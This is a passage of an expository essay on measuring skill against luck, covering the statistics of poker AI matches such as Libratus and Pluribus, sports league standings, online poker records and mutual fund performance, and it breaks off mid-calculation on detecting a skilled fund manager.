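Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus played four specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, in January 2017. The four played 120,000 hands over 20 days for $200,000, with $20,000 guaranteed to each and the remaining $120,000 depending on performance. Libratus won by 147 mbb/game, with a p-value of 0.0002. If neither side had an edge, a result at least this extreme would occur about once in 5,000 such matches. The p-value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/game.

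Libratus also dealt better with unfamiliar bet sizes, which Claudico had handled badly. In the later rounds it calculated a response to the exact bet. In the early rounds it still rounded bets to sizes for which it had a response, but each night it computed responses to some of the unfamiliar sizes its opponents had used most. Brown and Sandholm calculated their p-value as if every hand were an independent sample of the same contest, which is only approximately true because both the program and the humans were changing how they played.

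For comparison, a heads-up player who always folds loses 750 mbb/game, because folding gives up half a big blind in one hand and a whole one in the next. As a rule of thumb, a professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/game.

| Heads-up result | Hands | Margin (mbb/game) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico against four specialists | 80,000 | −92 | about 47–56 |
| DeepStack against 33 professionals, after AIVAT | 44,852 | +486 | about 20 |
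| Libratus against four specialists | 120,000 | +147 | about 40 |
| Professional's usual target | | +50 | |
| Always folding | | −750 | |

### Pluribus at a six-player table

Pluribus played in two formats. In one, a single copy of the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five humans at a time, drawn from 13 professionals who had each won at least $1 million at poker. The professionals knew which player was Pluribus but knew one another only by aliases, which let them track each opponent's habits.

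The players shared $50,000, and each received between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, depending on their luck-adjusted win rate (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). A player who improved by 10 mbb/game earned about five cents more per hand. These payments were closer to the incentives of an ordinary cash game than DeepStack's three prizes were.

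In the other format, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000. The copies had no information about who their opponent was and could not deliberately work together.

The heads-up benchmarks do not apply to these results. At a six-player table, a player posts the small blind once and the big blind once every six hands, so always folding loses 250 mbb/game. Kim and Sandholm write that poker players usually describe a win rate of 100 mbb/game as immense.

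| Six-player result | Hands | Margin (mbb/game) | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | +48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies against one professional | 10,000 | +32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Immense win rate | | +100 | | |
| Always folding | | −250 | | |

All the Pluribus margins are AIVAT scores. In actual chips, Pluribus lost 70 mbb/game to the five professionals, with a standard error of 88. If its true edge was 48 mbb/game, a result at least that bad would occur in about one in eleven such experiments. Outsiders cannot fully check the AIVAT correction because it uses Pluribus's probabilities for each action, which its developers have not released. Kim and Sandholm estimated Pluribus's win rate from the published hands alone, and their estimates were all negative, but the standard errors of 75 to 99 make them weak evidence either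 way.

The p-value of 0.028 also depends on a one-sided test, which can detect only whether Pluribus was better. A two-sided test, like the one DeepStack's developers used, would give about 0.056, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for Pluribus is stronger when both formats are combined. If it had no edge in either, two results this good together would occur about once in 500 attempts.

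The individual results are much less certain. Elias trailed by 40 mbb/game and Ferguson by 25, with standard errors of 22 and 20, so the results don't show which of the two played better. Pluribus's results were fairly steady over the 12 days, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that the humans found no weakness to exploit. But each half of that period had a standard error of about 35, so even a fall of 50 mbb/game from the first half to the second could easily have been chance.

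Multiplying each standard error by √10,000 gives the standard deviation of a single hand, which AIVAT reduced from 8.8 big blinds to 2.5. If Pluribus's true edge is 0.048 big blinds per hand, the square-root law gives the following chances of it being ahead.

| Hands | Ahead in actual chips | Ahead after AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 96% | nearly 100% |

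Over a single session, Pluribus is only slightly more likely to win than to lose. It would have to play about 134,000 hands to have a 98% chance of being ahead in actual chips. At the pace of the professionals in this experiment, who played about 180 hands an hour across four tables at once, this would take about 750 hours.

These figures assume that the true edge is 48 mbb/game, but the experiment measured it only roughly. If the true edge is 20 mbb/game, the chance of being ahead in chips after 100,000 hands falls to 76%. Even a few hands could change the measured average. The humans played 13 more hands than planned, which Brown and Sandholm left out. Including them would have raised the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/game.

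### Why the margins look modest

A program that is better than the best humans might be expected to win by more than 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Luck in the cards does not explain why the margin isn't larger, because, like luck in the coin tosses, it makes an edge harder to detect but does not reduce it.

The rules limit the edge in other ways. Weak starting hands are often clear folds for any competent player, so a better player gains nothing from those decisions. A heads-up player can also limit losses to 750 mbb/game by folding every hand. Five opponents who did this at Pluribus's table would lose a combined 1,250 mbb/game. Libratus won about a fifth of its limit and Pluribus about 4%, so both limits left plenty of room for larger wins.

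The specialists who faced Libratus probably did not play an exact equilibrium strategy. Against a heads-up opponent who does, even a perfect program can at best break even. Libratus won by 147 mbb/game, and the best strategy against the specialists would win at least as much, so their exploitability was probably at least that high, give or take the error in that figure. They were better than most of DeepStack's opponents, though the four who did best against DeepStack lost only 70 to 170 mbb/game. Margins between top humans can be just as large. Ganzfried mentions two challenge matches that specialists won by 139 and 247 mbb/game, though each lasted only 15,000 hands.

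The remaining explanation is the programs' cautious style, which probably matters a great deal. The equilibrium strategy for rock-paper-scissors only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper wins every time. Pluribus follows the same strategy whoever its opponents are. Libratus learned which bet sizes its opponents used, but Brown and Sandholm say it essentially did not try to exploit their mistakes.

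Lisý and Bowling showed how much money such a style can leave on the table. They built a simple opponent, local best response, that has access to a program's complete strategy. Whenever the program acts, local best response uses its strategy to update the probability of each of the 1,326 hands it could hold. It then compares its own options on the assumption that nobody will bet again after its next action. When there is no earlier bet to match, the value of betting an amount *a* is

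value = *f* × pot + (1 − *f*) × [*w* × (pot + *a*) − (1 − *w*) × *a*]

where *f* is the chance that the program folds and *w* is the chance of winning if it calls. For example, take a bet of 10 into a pot of 10, with a 50% chance of a fold and a 30% chance of winning after a call. The bet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5, so it pays to bet with a hand that usually loses when called.

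The three best programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition looked almost equal, with a winning margin below 24 mbb/game in each match between them. Lisý and Bowling tested two of them, Slumbot and Act1, along with older programs. Moravčík and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on DeepStack.

| Strategy | Largest loss to local best response (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4,675 |
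| Slumbot (2016) | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | 3,302 |
| Always folding | 750 |
| DeepStack | no loss found |

Slumbot and Act1 each lost at least four times as much to local best response as they would have by folding every hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more than Act1 to local best response. A close match between two programs is therefore weak evidence of how much a better-informed opponent could win from either.

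Most of the losses came from treating different hands as identical. Another program, which distinguished every hand but was built with only a few bet sizes, lost about 2,400 mbb/game when local best response used other sizes. These losses are minimum estimates, because local best response looks only one action ahead and can miss better plays. DeepStack may therefore still have a large weakness, even though local best response failed to beat it. In one setting, local best response lost 536 mbb/game to the program with few bet sizes, although a true best response under the same limits would have won 90 mbb/game.

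Strong players who do not look for these weaknesses win very little from them. Lisý and Bowling expected the winner of the 2016 competition, Baby Tartanian8, to be highly exploitable too, though they could not test it. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by only 63 mbb/game, less than half its margin against the human specialists.

Even players who look for weaknesses may find only a few. Four of the best specialists in the world spent two weeks looking for Claudico's mistakes and won 92 mbb/game. Programs from the same family lost thousands of mbb/game to local best response, though nobody tested Claudico this way, and its search in the last round may have made it harder to exploit. The main advantage of local best response was probably that it had access to its opponent's exact strategy, while the specialists had to work out Claudico's from the hands they saw.

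Learning an opponent's habits takes many hands. Suppose a situation comes up once in 200 hands and an opponent folds in it about half the time. Measuring the folding rate to within five percentage points takes 100 examples, or about 20,000 hands, and the opponent may have changed strategy by then. Brown and Sandholm say that existing methods for exploiting opponents need too many hands to match human ability outside small games. A player who departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent can also be exploited in return.

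The small margins by which Libratus and Pluribus won are therefore weak evidence that poker leaves little room for better play. A player who could work out an opponent's strategy from a few hundred hands might win far more than they did. How much more such a player could win against humans is unknown, because local best response needs the opponent's complete strategy, which no professional can supply.

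### Language models at the poker table

Researchers have also begun to test language models at poker. SpinGPT (2025) is a model trained for the game, and general-purpose models have played in Kaggle's Game Arena (February 2026) and in Poker Arena (June 2026). Whether these contests can rank the models depends on how many hands each pair plays and how the organisers remove luck from the score.

The table shows roughly how many heads-up hands two players must play for the better one to have a 98% chance of finishing ahead, based on the noise in DeepStack's match.

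| True gap in skill (mbb/game) | Hands needed, actual chips | Hands needed, with AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 9,000 | about 300 |
| 150 | about 100,000 | about 3,300 |
| 50 | about 920,000 | about 30,000 |

Over a final of 1,000 hands, the standard error in actual chips would be about 760 mbb/game, roughly what a player loses by folding every hand. That final could identify a very bad player but could not rank two good ones. A league of ten models has 45 pairs, so even with a 98% chance of ranking each pair correctly, about one would be in the wrong order.

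To get AIVAT's full benefit with a language model, the organisers might have to put the same decision to the model more than a thousand times, because AIVAT requires the probability of each action with every hand the model could hold. Correcting only for the cards reduces the number of hands needed by much less. Kim and Sandholm cite an earlier method of this kind that reduced the standard deviation in heads-up no-limit hold'em by up to about 23%, which cuts the number of hands needed by about 40%. On the Pluribus hands, the same method lowered the standard error only from 88 to 85.

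## Skill and luck in the records of sports teams and poker players

Researchers can correct a poker program's score for the luck of the cards because they know the odds of every deal. Nobody knows the odds of a lucky bounce in a football match, and most human poker players' records show only what they won. Analysts of sports and poker records therefore calculate how much results would vary if luck decided everything, and attribute any further variation to skill.

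### Splitting a season into skill and luck

Mauboussin's method for sports leagues comes from a theory of test scores. Connerly, in *Quantifying Skill in Sports with True Score Theory*, explains that it treats each team's result as the sum of its skill and its luck. If the two are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) also add up:

variance of results = variance of skill + variance of luck

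The method estimates the variance due to skill by subtracting the variance due to luck from the variance of winning percentages in the final standings. The variance due to luck is what would be expected in a league where a coin toss decided every game. Over *n* games, winning percentages in such a league have a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*, so their variance is 0.25/*n*.

In the 2015 season, each team in the National Football League (NFL) played 16 games of American football, while each team in Major League Baseball (MLB) played 162. The best NFL team, Carolina, won 15 games, and the two worst won three each. The best MLB team, St. Louis, won 100 games, and the worst, Philadelphia, won 63. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points, calculated from the full standings.

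| 2015 season | Games per team | Results | Luck (0.5/√*n*) | Skill | Luck's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL | 16 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 44% |
| MLB | 162 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38% |

The football teams differed nearly three times as much in skill as the baseball teams, but baseball's season is ten times as long, so luck accounted for a similar share of the variance in both leagues. With these differences in skill, luck's share falls to one half after about 13 games of football or 101 games of baseball.

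These shares are rough because each league has only about 30 teams. The variance of one season's results has a standard error of about a quarter of its value, so either share could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more. The two seasons therefore don't show which league depended more on luck. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, also object that the method ignores that some teams happen to face stronger opponents than others.

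Skill's share of the variance is also the factor *c* in the formula for regression to the mean. It was 0.56 for the 2015 NFL season. Carolina won 15 games that year, 7 more than the average of 8, so the best estimate of its true level is 8 + 0.56 × 7, or about 12 wins. The forecast for the next season should be lower still, because teams change. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, estimated that an NFL team keeps on average 69% of its advantage in strength from one season to the next. That lowers the forecast for 2016 to between 10 and 11 wins, but Carolina won six.

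The estimates become steadier over many seasons. Connerly put luck's share at 13% in the National Basketball Association (NBA), 27% in English Premier League football and 34% in baseball. His figure for tennis, 6%, is not comparable because he used players' lifetime records. Mauboussin ranked basketball nearest to skill and hockey nearest to luck, with the NFL fairly near the luck end. Gilbert and Wells attribute the NFL's position to its short season.

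### How often the better team wins

A ranking of seasons mixes the luck in each game with the number of games. To isolate single games, Lopez and colleagues used betting odds from 2006 to 2016, which contain more information than a win or a loss. In one example, the odds on a baseball game implied chances of 55.9% for Chicago and 46.1% for Arizona. These add up to 102% because they include the bookmaker's margin. Dividing both by 1.02 gives 54.8% and 45.2%.

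Lopez and colleagues checked these probabilities against the results and found no sign of bias in any of the four leagues. They then estimated each team's strength with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for home advantage, and used the estimates to simulate games between randomly chosen teams at a neutral ground. The better team's median chance of winning was 67% in the NBA, 64% in the NFL, 57% in the National Hockey League (NHL) and 56% in baseball. Its chance was above 75% in about a quarter of the basketball games, but almost never in hockey or baseball.

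These percentages describe what the betting market can predict. They would be higher if bettors could better judge the players' condition, so the noise implied by the percentages is an upper estimate of the irreducible noise.

Gilbert and Wells define luck differently, as the variation in results that differences in skill within a population of players don't explain. This includes dice and cards, but also a player's off days and being drawn against a weak opponent. They offer two ways to measure luck.

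One measure of luck is the share of uncertainty about a result that remains after learning who one competitor is, but not the opponent. Suppose half the teams in a league win 75% of their games and the other half win 25%. Without knowing either team, the result has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing one team reduces this to 0.81 bits, so the luck in the game is 0.81. For seasons between 2015 and 2017, luck was 0.90 to 0.93 in the NFL, 0.92 to 0.95 in the NBA, 0.97 to 0.98 in the NHL and 0.99 in baseball. These figures describe single games, and even a small amount of skill per game adds up over a season.

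The other measure applies the variance split to a single performance. Gilbert and Wells assume that each team's performance on the day equals its skill plus a random fluctuation, and that the better performance wins. Luck is then the fluctuation's share of the total variance:

luck = 1 / (1 + variance of skill)

where the variance of the fluctuation is set to 1. A league in which skill varies as much as daily form would score 0.5.

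*Randomness in Competitions* (2012) adds the effect of the schedule. It estimates the chance of an upset in each league, then calculates how often the strongest team would finish the season with the best record.

| League | Games per season | Better team wins (Lopez and colleagues) | Luck in one performance (Gilbert and Wells) | Strongest team finishes first (*Randomness in Competitions*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
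| NBA | 82 | 67% | 0.68–0.76 | 45% |
| NFL | 16 | 64% | 0.62–0.75 | 30% |
| NHL | 82 | 57% | 0.86–0.88 | 32% |
| MLB | 162 | 56% | 0.90 | 31% |

The methods all show that single games of hockey and baseball depend more on luck than games of basketball and American football, but they do not settle the order within each pair. Gilbert and Wells's figure for baseball is probably too low, because their calculation starts by assuming that skill and form vary equally, and 30 teams provide too little evidence to outweigh that assumption. Their 2015 figure implies that true winning percentages had a standard deviation of about 9 points, but the standard deviation in the actual standings, which also reflect luck, was only 6.3 points.

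Professional chess scores 0.64 on the same scale, and professional Go scores 0.59. A professional chess game therefore appears to involve about as much luck as an NFL game, although nothing in chess is random. Gilbert and Wells accept that results alone are not enough to separate the luck inherent in a game from the luck within one population of players.

### Why sports differ

Luck contributes a variance of 0.25/*n* to the fraction of games a team wins, where *n* is the number of games, so doubling the schedule halves this variance and leaves the variance of skill unchanged. This is why the strongest baseball team finishes first about as often as the strongest NFL team, despite the much greater luck in each baseball game. *Randomness in Competitions* suggests that a team that won every year would not serve a league well, and that one first place in three years may be about right for the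 strongest team. That is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why the strongest team finishes first about equally often in three very different leagues.

More scoring chances within a game likewise reduce the role of luck. A team with a 55% chance of winning each point wins 57% of games of three points and 84% of games of 101 points. Connerly uses this to explain why basketball, with its many baskets, depends less on luck than football or baseball. He adds that a star has more influence in a team of five than in a larger one. Baseball teams also vary in strength from day to day because they rotate their starting pitchers.

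How evenly teams are matched matters at least as much. Lopez and colleagues found that team strength varied 3.6 times as widely in the NBA as in baseball. Leagues have a reason to keep teams evenly matched, since uncertain results are supposed to attract spectators, and they usually give the worst teams the first choice of new players. But a team can lose on purpose to get an earlier choice, which may be why the weakest NBA teams are further from the average than the strongest.

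The combined effect is easiest to see in the playoffs. Lopez and colleagues calculate that a 16-team baseball playoff would need series of about 75 games in every round to favour the best teams as reliably as the NBA's playoffs do. A club that dismisses its manager after losing one short series is therefore acting on very little evidence.

### The paradox of skill

As competitors get better, luck can decide more of their results, which Mauboussin calls the paradox of skill. This happens when weaker competitors catch up with stronger ones, so differences in skill shrink while the amount of luck stays the same. In the 2015 baseball season, for example, halving the variance of skill would have raised luck's share of the variance in results from 38% to 55%, even if every player had improved.

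The best-known example comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In 1941 Ted Williams had a batting average of .406, meaning he got a hit in 40.6% of his official turns at bat. No major-league player has reached .400 over a season since. Gould argued that batters had improved, but pitchers had improved with them, so the league average stayed around .260 to .270. The gap between the best batters and the others had shrunk. Advisor Perspectives reports Mauboussin's calculation that Williams was four standard deviations above the average, and that a batter equally far above it in 2011 would have hit only .380.

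Mauboussin then looked at the Olympic marathon, where luck plays a smaller part and any narrowing of skill should be easier to see. Between 1932 and 2008, the men's winning time fell by about 25 minutes, and the gap between first and twentieth place shrank from 40 minutes to nine. Some of the smaller gap may reflect a larger field in 2008, since more entrants would bring twentieth place closer to the winner even if the typical runner had not changed. The marathon also shows only half of the paradox, because the runners converged but their finishing order may still depend mostly on skill.

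Basketball fits the paradox less well. Players have surely improved, yet the spread between NBA teams has reportedly grown. Connerly expected luck's share to rise over time but found no clear trend in either the NBA from 1980 to 2024 or baseball from 1980 to 2022. He attributes this to the short seasons. Single-season estimates do vary a lot, and Gilbert and Wells's estimate for the NBA rose from 0.68 to 0.76 in one year. Another possible reason is that exceptional players are scarce and a few teams can collect several of them, so better play need not make the teams more equal. Rising skill therefore makes luck more important only if competitors also become more equal, which may not have happened in basketball.

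The paradox also doesn't cover an entrant far better than the rest of the field. A baseball team with a 90% chance of winning every game would win about 146 of its 162 games, give or take four, in a league where luck now accounts for more than a third of the variance. Nobody knows whether such a team is possible. The strongest baseball team that Lopez and colleagues found in eleven seasons had only about a 62% chance of beating an average opponent.

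### Do poker players' results persist?

Poker has no fixed league of teams, so researchers test whether players who did well in the past keep doing well. *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker* (Levitt and Miles, 2011) examined the 2010 World Series of Poker, a set of 57 tournaments in Las Vegas. Players pay an entry fee for a stack of chips and leave when they lose them all. About one entrant in ten wins a prize, and the largest prizes go to the last few players left.

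Before looking at the results, Levitt and Miles classified 720 of the 32,496 entrants as highly skilled. They chose past winners, the leading money winners of 2009 and players on published rankings. This group earned an average return of 30.5% on its entry fees, while everyone else lost 15.6%. The organisers kept an average of 7.5% of the fees, so a player of average ability should expect to lose money.

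One tournament, the Main Event, took in 36% of all the money players paid. Without it, the skilled players' return falls to 9.8% and everyone else's loss to 13.8%, and the gap shrinks from 46 percentage points to 24. The skilled players were only 12% more likely than average to win a prize and 19% more likely to reach the final table. Their advantage as a group is clear, but its size depends heavily on a few large prizes. One summer of tournaments could not show which of the 720 skilled players were the best.

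An earlier study by Croson, Fishman and Pope used only players who finished in the top 18 of a tournament. Levitt and Miles point out that this can mistake a risky style for skill. A player who gambles early will often go out early, and those failures are missing from the data. When the gamble succeeds, the player reaches the last 18 with many chips and tends to finish high. Complete lists of entrants, which became available in 2010, avoid this problem.

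Online records contain far more hands. Potter van Loon and colleagues had 456 million results, one for each player in each hand, from more than 600,000 accounts. They took everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first half of the year and ranked them by win rate divided by standard error. They then ranked those who were still playing in the second half. If results were pure luck, a player from the top tenth of the first ranking would have a 10% chance of finishing in any given tenth of the second.

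| Group in the first half-year | In the top tenth in the second | In the bottom tenth in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1% | 32.8% | 3.4% |
| Best 10% | 20.7% | 5.4% |
| Worst 10% | 5.2% | 18.5% |
| Worst 1% | 2.7% | 32.0% |

Good and bad results both persisted, but a single player's earlier results were a poor predictor of later ones. A player's score in the first half-year explained only about 5% of the variation in scores in the second. Potter van Loon and colleagues then sorted the players into 100 groups by earlier rank and treated each group as a single player with about two million hands. The groups' earlier scores explained 80% of the variation in their later scores. The players' skill was the same in both calculations, but luck largely cancelled out within the groups.

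Part of this persistence might have come from money instead of skill. Players with little money have to stop after a run of losses, which leaves them with a bad average that later hands cannot correct. To check, the researchers compared each player's first 1,000 hands with the next 1,000, then repeated the comparison with sets of 5,000 and 10,000 hands. Results still persisted. After a correction for noise in the earlier results, the differences in skill between players appeared almost constant from one set to the next.

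### How many hands before skill outweighs luck

In many countries, poker's legal status depends on whether skill or chance predominates, so researchers have tried to determine when skill does. Like Jerdee and Newman, Potter van Loon and colleagues suppose that either skill or a coin toss decides who finishes ahead. Skill predominates when it decides more than half the time, which means the better player finishes ahead more than 75% of the time, since that player also wins half the coin tosses. Between the best and worst 1% of online players, skill predominated after 1,471 hands, or 19 to 25 hours at one table. Between the best and worst 10%, it took 6,512 hands. Fiedler and Rock put the threshold at about 750 hands.

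The threshold depends on who is playing. If two players differ by only 5 big blinds per 100 hands, instead of the 21.2 between the best and worst 1%, the square-root law gives a threshold of about 26,000 hands, assuming the same noise per hand. A court's answer to whether poker is mainly a game of skill would therefore depend on which players it compared.

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, tried to avoid this by comparing poker with other games. They calculated Elo ratings for the players of each game and used the standard deviation of the ratings to measure how much skill the game involves. Ratings spread out in a game of skill because they predict the winner well, while in a game of pure chance they should end up almost the same.

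As a benchmark, they replaced a random half of the results in a large chess dataset with coin flips, adjusted to keep the usual number of draws. They call a game mainly one of skill if its ratings spread more widely than in this "50%-chess". Ratings in both poker and backgammon spread less widely. To make the spread of chess ratings as narrow as poker's, they had to replace about 75% of the chess results.

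According to Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker*, skill still prevails in the long run. After about 100 games, a player rated one standard deviation above the opponent seems to have a 75% chance of having won more of them, which corresponds to winning about 53% of single games. A "game" here is a complete contest that ends with a ranking of the players, so the number of games is not comparable with thresholds measured in hands.

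Lambrecht found that the spread of ratings also varies within poker, and is narrower in faster formats and at higher stakes. Faster formats probably leave less room for skill, while high stakes may attract players who are all good, as the paradox of skill would suggest. The pattern for stakes is less clear in Potter van Loon and colleagues' data, where the correlation between players' ranks in the two half-years was 0.09 at the lowest stakes, 0.15 at medium stakes and 0.12 at the highest.

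A narrow spread can therefore mean that poker involves much luck or that its players are similarly skilled, the same ambiguity that affected Jerdee and Newman's fits. The spread also leaves out every mistake the players have in common. Suppose they all fold a certain kind of hand too often. The error puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others, so it affects neither their ratings nor the persistence of their results. A newcomer who noticed it could win money from all of them, but their past records would not show how much.

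## Investment funds and the efficiency of markets

A poker player who discovers a mistake that everyone makes can profit from it for as long as the others keep making it, but an investor who trades on a mistake in a share price corrects it. Suppose a share costs $100 and one investor has worked out that it is worth $110. Buying raises the price, say by $1 for every 10,000 shares, and the investor pays the higher price on the whole purchase. The investor then makes the largest profit, $250,000, by buying 50,000 shares at $105. Having more money would not help, because buying more shares would raise the price enough to reduce the total profit.

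If nine investors work this out independently, each does best by buying 10,000 shares. The price rises to $109, and each makes only $10,000. With 99 investors, the price reaches $109.90 and each makes just $100, even though all of them are right about the share.

### The efficient market hypothesis

Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, coined the term "efficient markets" in 1965, according to Tully (2013), in *What can you learn from Mr. Efficient Markets now?*. In 1970 he defined an efficient market as one whose prices fully reflect all available information. Franzoni (2026), in *Empirical Asset Pricing*, considers this definition too vague to test. Researchers instead test the claim that nobody can earn an excess return by trading on a given body of information. That information is past prices in the weak form of the hypothesis, all public information in the semi-strong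 form, and all public and inside information in the strong form.

Any such test needs a figure for the return an investor should expect for the risk taken:

excess return = actual return − normal return for that risk

The normal return comes from a model, so any test of market efficiency also tests that model, which is known as the joint-hypothesis problem. Value shares, which are cheap relative to a company's earnings or assets, have beaten the US market since 1926, by about three percentage points a year among large companies. They were no more sensitive to market swings than other shares, so they earned an excess return under the older model, which counts only that sensitivity as risk. In 1993 Fama and Kenneth French proposed a model that also treats small size and a low price as risks, which makes most of that return normal. Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in economics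 with Fama, thinks fear and crowd psychology often push prices away from what shares are worth. Returns alone cannot settle the argument, because a risk missing from the model and a mistake common among investors can produce the same pattern of returns.

The problem nearly disappears over very short periods. The market rises by only about 0.04% on an average day, so the choice of model hardly affects a measurement of how prices respond to news within a day or two. Franzoni regards studies of this kind as the cleanest tests available. The first, by Fama and three colleagues in 1969, found that prices had fully absorbed the news by the time it came out. In 1990, Bernard and Thomas showed an exception, which is that prices keep drifting up after unexpectedly good earnings and down after bad ones.

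Patterns in old prices can also mislead researchers who know what happened later. Martin and Nagel (2022), whose model Franzoni explains, imagine investors who must learn from limited data which features of a company predict its profits. Suppose the true effect of one feature is 1, but cautious investors estimate it at 0.6. Shares with that feature will be too cheap, and a researcher who later has the complete data will find that they earned unusually high returns. But the investors made the best possible use of the data they had, and nobody with the same data could have profited from the pattern at the time.

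### Why prices cannot be perfect

Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that a market cannot be perfectly efficient if information costs money. If prices revealed everything that informed traders know, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who read the same information from the price for free, so traders would stop paying for research. If nobody did research, prices would contain no information, but that could not last either, because the first trader to pay for research could profit from it.

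Their model has one risky asset, whose return is the sum of two parts:

return = θ + ε

Any trader can learn θ by paying a cost *c*, but nobody can observe ε. Traders who do not pay try to infer θ from the price. They cannot do so exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies. A high price may mean that informed traders have good news, or only that little of the asset is for sale. Traders go on buying information until it is no longer worth its cost, which happens when

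variance of the return for the uninformed / variance for the informed = e^(2*ac*)

where *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. If *ac* is 0.05, the uninformed face about 10.5% more variance than the informed, and that disadvantage is just small enough for them to put up with.

The part of θ that the price fails to reveal, as a share of its variance, is

hidden share = (e^(2*ac*) − 1) × variance of ε / variance of θ

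If θ and ε have equal variance, the price in this example fails to reveal 10.5% of what research could discover. Halving the cost of research reduces this share to about 5%. A more erratic supply leaves the share unchanged, because it also makes research more profitable, and enough extra traders pay for information to offset the added noise exactly. But ε accounts for half the variance of the return, however cheap research becomes.

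Grossman and Stiglitz proved these results only for a special case with identical traders and a single piece of information at a fixed price, but the basic argument needs much weaker assumptions. Investment firms will pay for research only if they expect to earn the money back, so some mispricing has to remain. Most of the evidence on how much remains comes from the records of professional investors.

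### Separating skilled funds from lucky ones

A mutual fund pools many people's money and invests it for them. An active fund's manager chooses what to buy, while an index fund holds the shares in an index. Fama points out that when one active investor beats the market, others must fall short of it by the same amount, so active investing is a zero-sum game before costs and a losing one after them. It resembles a poker tournament in which the organisers keep part of the entry fees. Active funds as a group could still beat the market at the expense of other investors.

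Researchers have looked for such winners since at least 1933, when Alfred Cowles examined the best individual records of stock market forecasters. According to *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026), he concluded that these records were probably due to chance. Jensen (1968) compared 115 American funds with portfolios of equal market risk. According to Franzoni, the funds returned about 1% a year less than those portfolios after fees and roughly the same before fees. In 1989 Ippolito reported that funds had beaten their benchmark by 0.83% a year, but that advantage disappears under a model that accounts for small companies and value shares.

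Carhart (1997) tested whether funds' success persists by ranking them each year on their returns over the previous year. The top tenth went on to earn about eight percentage points more than the bottom tenth. Much of this gap came from momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen over the past year to keep rising for a while. Last year's best funds still held many of last year's best shares. After he allowed for momentum, the leading funds no longer outperformed.

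An average near zero is consistent with some managers being very good and others very bad. But among thousands of funds, luck alone will produce some impressive records. Suppose 3,000 managers have no skill and their yearly excess returns have a standard deviation of five percentage points. Over ten years, their average excess returns would have a standard deviation of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. About 68 of them would therefore beat the market by an average of more than 3.2 points a year over the decade.

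Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, compared real funds with simulated funds that had no skill. As the economist John Cochrane explains in a set of notes, they estimated each fund's average excess return and kept the monthly variation that the risk model did not explain. They then set every fund's true excess return to zero and created new histories by drawing months at random. Each draw used the same month for all the funds, which preserved shocks that hit many of them at once. If real excess returns are more widely spread than the simulated ones, luck alone cannot explain them.

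After costs, few real funds performed well enough to suggest that their managers had the skill to cover their fees. When Fama and French added the funds' expenses back, they found signs of skill among the very best funds and of negative skill among the very worst. Tully reports that about 65% of the more than 3,100 funds trailed passive portfolios of similar risk.

How many managers appear to beat luck depends on how the simulation treats shared shocks. In *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance*, Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) compared Fama and French's method with an earlier one by Kosowski and colleagues, which produces a narrower range of results from luck alone. Kosowski and colleagues had applied their method to 1,788 American funds and calculated that luck would give nine of them an excess return of 10% a year over five years. Blake and colleagues note that 29 funds achieved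 it. Among British funds before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck under the earlier method, and all of them failed under Fama and French's.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated how many funds have skill without trying to identify each one. They calculated a p-value for each fund, assuming that its true excess return was zero. For funds where this is true, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of very good and very bad funds cluster near 0. Suppose 600 of 2,000 funds have p-values above 0.6. Nearly all of these have zero true excess return, and they should make up 40% of all such funds, so there are about 1,500 in total. If each of those has a 5% chance of passing a test for skill by luck, about 75 will pass. If 100 funds pass altogether, only about 25 are skilled.

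By this method, Barras and colleagues classified 75% of funds as having a true excess return of zero after expenses. They found a significant proportion of skilled funds before 1996 but almost none by 2006. In *Filtering the Luck Out of Mutual Fund Performance Data*, LeCompte cites a 2008 draft in which 0.6% of 2,076 funds were skilled and 26.6% had truly negative returns after expenses. Barras and colleagues attributed the decline in skilled funds partly to fewer managers being able to pick shares well and partly to expenses that stayed higher than the value managers added.

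Many of the funds classified as zero funds probably have true excess returns above or below zero. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, tested the method on simulated funds whose true excess returns they knew. Among funds with a true excess return of plus or minus 2% a year, it misclassified 65% as zero funds, because a difference that small is hard to detect when a fund's returns vary so much. The 75% figure is therefore an estimate of how many funds look like zero funds, and the share with some skill may be well above 0.6%.

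### How long it takes to detect a skilled manager

Take a manager who beats the benchmark by 2.5 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of five points. The usual test divides the measured average by its standard error to get a t-statistic, and counts a value of 2 or more as significant. After *T* years the manager can expect

*t* = (2.5 / 5) × √*T* = 0.5√*T*

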